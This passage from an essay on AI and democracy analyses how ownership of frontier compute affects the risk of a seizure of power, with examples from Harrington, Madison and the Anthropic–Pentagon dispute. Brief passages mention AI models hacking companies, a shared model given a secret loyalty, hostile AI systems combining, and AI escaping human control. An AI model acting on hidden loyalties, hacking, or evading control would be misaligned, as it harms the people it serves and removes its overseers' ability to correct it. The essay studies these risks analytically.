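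Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people once rulers could use AI to detect plots and drones to defeat an uprising. They are more hopeful about following Norway's example. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has remained a democracy, but it had honest courts and a capable civil service before it found oil. A study they cite, by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

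Scholars dispute the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Even if they are right, AI could be worse for democracy than oil, because it could replace the people whom oil states still need to run ministries and serve in the army.

Citizens who lived on AI dividends would be like Norway's citizens if their elections and courts still worked, and like Equatorial Guinea's if they didn't. The dividends couldn't protect those institutions, because the government could stop the payments. Drago and Laine support a public fund that would be required to pay citizens, but they also want AI tools that keep people useful and let many of them control their own systems. They say people should worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement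 where you have no power".

The history of bronze and iron weapons explains why Drago and Laine care so much about which technologies people build. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was cheap enough to arm much of the population, and Drago and Laine report that power then spread and inequality fell. Frontier compute is closer to bronze, while an open model on a home computer is closer to iron. But the open model would protect its owner only if it remained useful against systems that few people could afford.

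### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also starts from the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because an economy needs workers and customers, and a police force needs officers, who might refuse to attack their neighbours. AI could weaken this second kind of influence even if every system did what its owner asked. Ministries would automate to save money and companies would automate to match their rivals, without anyone having to seize power.

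Owning capital doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who still have plenty of money from shares, redistribution or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy does. American consumers' spending now makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Suppose it grows by 5 per cent a year for twenty years, while an economy increasingly run by and for AI grows by 15 per cent:

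70% × (1.05 ÷ 1.15)^20 ≈ 11 per cent

Households would spend more than two and a half times as much as before but account for only about a ninth of the economy, so companies would have much less reason to care what households wanted.

Paying people through the state creates another problem. Governments that depend on taxpayers have to keep them productive and cooperative. If the state instead collected the wealth from AI and handed it out, Kulveit and colleagues argue, citizens would lose their economic leverage over the state and become dependent on it for income.

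Owners with real votes would be better placed to resist than people who only receive a dividend, because they could tell a company not to delegate a decision to AI. But if AI decided faster and better, a company whose owners insisted on approving everything would lose business to a competitor whose owners didn't.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people who still have votes could slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway both voters and governments, but they don't show that voters would lose this contest. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a world in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as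 a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### Withholding compute

Owners might still be able to resist by switching off their compute. A usurper whose army and ministries ran on that compute would depend on the owners as Kapp depended on railway workers.

A strike by owners would be easier to break than a strike by workers, because soldiers can occupy a data centre but can't seize the skills of a railwayman who has gone home. The soldiers would still need engineers, electricity and working models to run the data centre, so owners would have some leverage as long as supplying these depended on people. Small shareholders couldn't shut it down themselves, since managers control its operations.

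Having many rival owners could even make a strike less effective. Suppose four companies could each supply the AI that a usurper needs, and each has an even chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is:

0.5^4 ≈ 6 per cent

Kapp needed thousands of officials and workers to cooperate at once, whereas this usurper needs only one willing supplier. Independent owners can therefore block a usurper who needs most of their machines, but not one who needs only the machines of any one company. If their own systems were good enough, the owners might still use them to expose him or protect other people's networks.

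### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government's dispute with Anthropic tests what one owner can refuse. It was not a coup, since the government was elected and asked only for uses it considered lawful.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy that limited how it could use the model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account of what followed. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

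No American company had publicly received this label before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), and Congress had written the laws to protect military systems from enemy sabotage. The label stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars.

The government says it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. It also argues that a supplier's restrictions could disable a system during an operation. A republican could sympathise with part of this, since the executives who set those restrictions don't answer to voters.

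The courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one as a violation of Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system would fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the label.

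The majority treated the supplier's ability to make its product refuse as a security risk, but soldiers' ability to refuse made coups like Kapp's difficult. Forethought had recommended restrictions in government contracts as a safeguard, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. But the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's terms by excluding the company and buying elsewhere. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

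Anthropic survived the pressure, as its stock-market listing in November showed, but a smaller company that depended on government work might have given in. A few executives decided to refuse, and it isn't clear that a million voting shareholders would have done the same with billions of dollars at stake.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By early December the court had not announced a decision, so the designation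 it upheld remained in force nine months after Hegseth imposed it.

Courts can move faster. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months, and he gave the mills back. Even a ruling that quick would come too late to stop a coup that succeeds in a few days. The ruling also worked because Truman obeyed it. If he hadn't, he would have needed officials and perhaps soldiers to hold the mills, and some of them might have refused to defy the court. A president with machines to do that work could ignore the court more safely, whoever owned the mills.

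## What the argument predicts if frontier compute is broadly owned

No country has spread the ownership of frontier compute among its citizens, so nobody can test the republican argument against a real case. Its defenders can still make predictions, but these depend heavily on what "owning" means, as four imagined societies show. Each has 100 million adults, an elected government, an army, and frontier data centres that earn $500 billion a year after costs. Every adult in all four has an equal claim on the compute, but the societies differ in what people can do with that claim.

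Defenders of the argument need to state their prediction in advance. Otherwise, if a coup succeeds in a country full of shareholders, they can say that the shareholders never really owned anything. The prediction to test is that a seizure of power is less likely when most citizens hold an equal claim on frontier compute. Critics who follow Madison doubt this because they expect factions under any distribution of property and rely on divided institutions to restrain them. Other critics follow Berle and Means and ask who directs the machines, which may not be the people who own them.

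### Dividends without votes

In the first society, each adult holds one share that pays $5,000 a year and carries no vote. The directors choose their own successors.

A republican expects the dividend to weaken the motive for revolt by giving people something to lose. It might also help them resist, since a striker with $5,000 can hold out longer than one with nothing. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that some theorists have used the republican idea of liberty to defend a universal basic income. But the dividend does little to stop anyone from acquiring the means to seize power, because the directors can still sell computing to anyone they like.

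Madison's heirs expect a fight over who counts as a shareholder. If a majority struck 20 million people off the register, everyone else would gain:

$500 billion ÷ 80 million = $6,250 each

They would want courts that protect the register, however contented the shareholders seemed.

Critics who stress control expect the dividend to help a usurper. He could seize the company and raise everyone's payment by $1,000, which would cost $100 billion, or a fifth of the company's earnings. Many people who might have resisted would then have a reason to wait and see.

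### A fund that votes for everyone

In the second society, citizens nominally own the data centres through a national fund, and nine trustees vote on their behalf. Harrington called a country with one dominant landlord an absolute monarchy, so a careful follower of his would worry about this fund. A faction would be more tempted to capture it than any single company, and would need only five trustees to control the data centres. To stop the faction, citizens could rely only on elections, protest or the trustees' consciences.

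Madison's heirs would try to divide the fund. Suppose five regional funds had nine trustees each, and any major decision needed the agreement of three funds. A plotter would then need a majority in each of the three:

3 × 5 = 15 trustees

If a third of the seats came up for appointment each year, a party with no trustees would also need two rounds to win a majority. That would stop a quick takeover, but a party that dismantles checks over ten years could wait.

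*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a related federalist case. It supports public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies, but it warns that too much centralisation creates single points of failure. It also warns that widely distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit everyone at once, so dividing the fund has a drawback.

Critics who stress control would focus on the trustees' suppliers rather than the trustees themselves. Lovén warns that national AI systems, which join chips, data centres and models under one country's control, tend to come under the influence of a few favoured companies as those companies win the contracts. The trustees might then hold every vote but still depend on one supplier's engineers to tell them what the machines were doing.

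### An allotment of inference

The third society gives everyone the same amount of computing time on finished models each month, much like Altman's universal basic compute. People can use their allotment, rent it out or sell it permanently.

This is closer to a smallholding, because the holder decides what the machine does. Someone could use an allotment to run a business, check what a new law would change, or organise a protest. A republican therefore expects it to strengthen resistance and spread some of the means of power, as long as people keep it. Suppose 5 per cent of the remaining holders sell each year. The share who still have their allotments after 27 years is:

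0.95^27 ≈ 25 per cent

If a few buyers acquired three-quarters of the compute allotments, they would reach Harrington's threshold for secure rule by a few. Renting could also be dangerous, even though holders get their allotments back. Someone who rented most of the country's allotments for a week would control them for that week, which might be long enough for a coup.

Collecting inference could also help a buyer overtake the companies that train models. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that AI able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. A government that distributed inference because it seemed less dangerous than training might find that it had become just as dangerous.

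Madison relied on distance to keep members of a factious majority from finding one another. Personal AI agents could introduce millions of like-minded people in an afternoon. Followers of Madison would therefore expect compute allotments to help a majority that wanted to oppress a minority as much as they helped the minority.

Critics who stress control would ask who could turn an allotment off. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, the law professor Goodman (2026) objects that under Zuckerberg's plan a few companies would own and allocate the means that were supposed to free everyone else. She wants companies to serve customers on equal terms and disclose who gets their computing capacity. She also wants public compute that no company controls, and suggests requiring data-centre builders to reserve some capacity for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as American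 cable companies had to reserve public-access channels.

Those rules might protect an allotment better than legal title would. But they are weaker protection in a self-coup, because the government that enforces them would also be ordering companies to cut people off.

### Fifty cooperatives

In the last society, fifty cooperatives own the data centres. Each has two million members, who elect its managers. A republican should expect the most protection here, because a plotter must win over several independent organisations while the others use their own systems to resist.

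Suppose a plot needs an AI system that takes half the country's compute to train. Twenty-five cooperatives would have to join. But Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slowest of those rates, the number of cooperatives that the plot needs after two years is:

25 ÷ 3² ≈ 2.8

Three cooperatives could then carry out the plot, and a year later one would be enough. This applies to a plot that needs a fixed level of AI capability. If the plotters need better AI than the other cooperatives have, the number of cooperatives required may not fall, because the others' AI is improving too.

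Those who follow Madison would welcome cooperatives that differed in region, religion and trade, and would fear mergers among them. Critics who stress control would doubt that the fifty cooperatives were separate in practice. In a cooperative of two million people, members have little more reason to watch the managers than small shareholders do. Lovén argues that public-compute cooperatives are necessary for democracy but insufficient without principles for deciding who gets the compute.

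The cooperatives might also share a model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together when they rely on shared models. If all fifty cooperatives ran the same downloaded model and someone had given it a secret loyalty, every cooperative would be running a model with that loyalty, even though each had its own managers.

The table lists events that would help to settle the question in each society.

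| Society | For the argument | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends without votes | Shareholders strike against a leader who cancels elections, even though he keeps paying them | Protest fades while the payments continue, and managers do the new ruler's work |
| Voting fund | Trustees refuse an unlawful demand from the party that appointed them | Trustees vote in party blocs and lose their seats when the president changes |
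| Allotment of inference | Few people sell in a recession, and allotments keep working during protests | A few buyers collect most allotments, or an operator cuts off a rebellious region |
| Cooperatives | The army, police and courts use systems from different cooperatives, and some refuse unlawful orders | Cooperatives merge, depend on one chip supplier, or compete to serve a usurper |

None of these events would prove much on its own. If trustees resisted a president, the reason might be their secure terms of office rather than public ownership. The best comparison would be with a country that had similar courts, elections and soldiers but narrow ownership. An army that ran its weapons on its own servers could ignore the owners in any of the four societies.

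### The danger of many holders

Some people oppose spreading powerful AI because more holders mean more people who could do great harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one of the clearest versions of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur together. Someone who can engineer a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill people but can't do the science. If everyone has powerful AI, the loner gains that ability.

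Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccinating a country takes a lot of organisation. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders might keep up if they spend enough. He says Anthropic's tests by mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He concedes that few disturbed people may have the patience for a project that takes months, but he doesn't want to rely on that, since one attack could kill millions.

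The number of holders matters a great deal here. Suppose each of the fifty cooperatives has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a mass murderer use its systems, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 per cent

A single custodian who was equally careless would have a 1 per cent chance. But broad ownership is safer against a seizure of power, because one treacherous cooperative would face forty-nine others, while a treacherous custodian may face nobody with comparable AI.

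In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes fixed capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, from being at the frontier. A terrorist needs a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper. Someone who wants to overpower a state that has good AI probably needs better AI than the state has. Spreading compute could therefore make mass murder easier and a seizure of power harder.

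Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that spreading compute may be impossible to undo. He wants governments to keep the option of stopping dangerous AI development later. Because training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one, he proposes that governments gather large clusters into monitored data centres and forbid training above a certain size. He argues that once a dangerous model exists, nobody may be able to prove that every copy is gone, since the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

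His proposal concerns where chips are and how they are used more than who owns them. Dividends, a public fund and cooperatives could all coexist with monitored sites. But he would also restrict research on distributed training, which might let small owners build models together. And if governments misused their power to stop training, independent owners would have lost an important defence.

Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, raises a similar worry about Zuckerberg's essay in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in the fantasy series *House of the Dragon*. One family enforced a brutal peace while it held all the dragons, and a ruinous civil war followed when two sides had them. Newton points out that nobody in the story suggested giving everyone a dragon for safety. He grants that concentrated AI power is terrifying, but says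 Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg anticipates this objection and answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He would control physical materials and change course if attacks began. That approach is reasonable for a danger that starts small, but Newton argues that a pandemic may not start small.

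Other critics doubt that anyone can control the technology. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that AI models, including one of Meta's, have hacked other companies at least three times. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for a pause. If he is right, the main problem is controlling the systems, and neither broad nor concentrated ownership solves it.

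### The danger of one custodian

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nobody else would have a system that could counter theirs. He assumes that defenders will have more compute than attackers, and in some cases better models.

Amodei partly agrees. He worries more about powerful organisations seizing control than about individuals causing destruction. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have "fingers on the button". He thinks defending against a state with powerful AI requires comparably powerful AI.

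Amodei wants a balance of power between governments, with democracies ahead. Yet he admits that rival states could hold one another in check while each repressed its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. This admission gives republicans a strong argument for broad ownership. Amodei instead proposes limiting what governments may do with AI and supervising companies closely, and he doesn't propose giving citizens control of frontier systems.

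In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access won't work for long because publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open releases, and keep adding powers as the technology improved. They recall that the United States restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

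Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to hurt, by fixing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that defenders can use the same tools as attackers and know their own systems better. But they accept that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has been slow to help.

Toner uses a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of restriction. If bombs needed less and less uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. She says this may fail if AI advances very quickly, and that it isn't a plan for AI systems that escape human control.

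The buffer may already be too short. Toner wrote in 2025 that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. If the buffer is now only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, it will end before most hospitals have replaced their software.

*Falling AI costs and the proliferation of offensive* explains why attack and defence matter so much to this dispute. Governments lost their monopoly on encryption once computers became cheap, and the result was mostly good because encryption protects people. If cheap computers had made codes easier to break, losing that monopoly would have been a disaster. The writer expects AI to help attackers in many fields and, in the discussion below the essay, prefers one state project to several competing ones. The project would divide power internally, as the chain of command for nuclear weapons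 does, so that nobody could easily misuse it.

That is a more serious answer to the fear of tyranny than trusting one good ruler. But the nuclear chain of command works partly because people in it can refuse orders, and an automated project would have fewer such people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single project that the United States would lead with its allies. It concedes that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, but adds that rising costs may leave very few anyway. The reduction would still remove every rival that could expose an abuse.

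People disagree about how far behind defenders can be and still hold out. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to run AI on their own machines and wants society to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting every attacker. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) answers that we deal with murder by catching murderers, since we can't give everyone body armour. He thinks defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would probably lose. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replies that factories and weapons take years to build, so a six-month lead may not matter much. Lukas Finnveden adds that several AI systems hostile to humans might combine and divide the spoils, in which case having more of them would not protect people.

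Cooperatives with slightly older models could help to defeat a seizure if Davidson is right. But if Kokotajlo is right, only the owners of the very best systems could make a difference, and distributing last year's compute would achieve little. Zuckerberg values even a two-month lead very highly, though he is talking about commercial competition. This is in some tension with his hope that the free version of a personal agent will help ordinary people balance the power of large institutions.

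Part of the dispute disappears once ownership is separated from access, because most of the case for restriction concerns who can use dangerous capabilities, while most of the case against a single custodian concerns control of everything else. Fifty cooperatives could share control of frontier systems and still agree not to offer the public help with virology. They would need to enforce that agreement on one another, and a single careless member could undermine it.

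### Countries that rent their compute

Spreading ownership within a country may do little for its independence. Harrington held that property determines who rules a nation at home, but that a province obeys whatever foreign country has the "overbalance", meaning an advantage in government, arms or position. He therefore would not let a province's own landowners govern it. He noted that Spain sent officials from home to govern its American colonies and excluded the creoles, the locally born descendants of Spaniards.

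On this view, a country that rents its frontier compute from abroad is something like a province, even if its citizens hold equal shares in the local data centre, because the foreign supplier can stop sending chips or switch off the models. Most countries are in this position, since most recent AI compute has gone to the United States. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, the distribution of property in the customers' countries made no difference.

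In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue that access to AI in Southeast Asia will depend on who controls the chips, energy and infrastructure. Meta could give people better tools and still become more powerful because everyone relied on it. They point to SEA-LION, a language model that Singapore developed around the region's languages, as an example of AI with local roots. Such a model helps most if the country also has the chips to run it.

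A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres has some leverage because they are on its soil. Amodei warns that governments could seize such data centres and use the AI inside, though this wouldn't let them advance the frontier, and they would still need foreigners for the next generation of models.

Small countries can also hold an overbalance. Harrington's example was the king of Denmark, a fairly weak ruler who charged the ships of much stronger countries to pass through the Sound, the strait into the Baltic. Denmark collected the toll until 1857, when the shipping nations paid to end it. The Netherlands is in a similar position today, because a Dutch company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories need.

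Harrington expected the American colonies to "wean themselves" when they came of age, and thirteen British colonies declared independence in 1776. Landownership was widespread among their white settlers, and Britain couldn't shut down their farms. French money and ships helped the colonists win, but they lived off their farms while they fought. A country can test whether it has an equivalent by asking how long its hospitals and ministries could run if its foreign compute supplier stopped service tomorrow. With downloaded models and some chips of its own, it might keep them running for years on gradually ageing systems.

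If one country alone had powerful AI, it could threaten other countries' sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that rival governments might risk nuclear war to prevent this. It considers ways the leading country could reassure them, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, though the leading country could rewrite those rules later.

Broad ownership in the leading country wouldn't protect foreigners and could make their position worse. If every American received a dividend from the compute that other countries rented, most American voters would have a reason to keep those countries renting. This is consistent with Harrington's own view, since he wanted the equal citizens of Oceana to acquire provinces.
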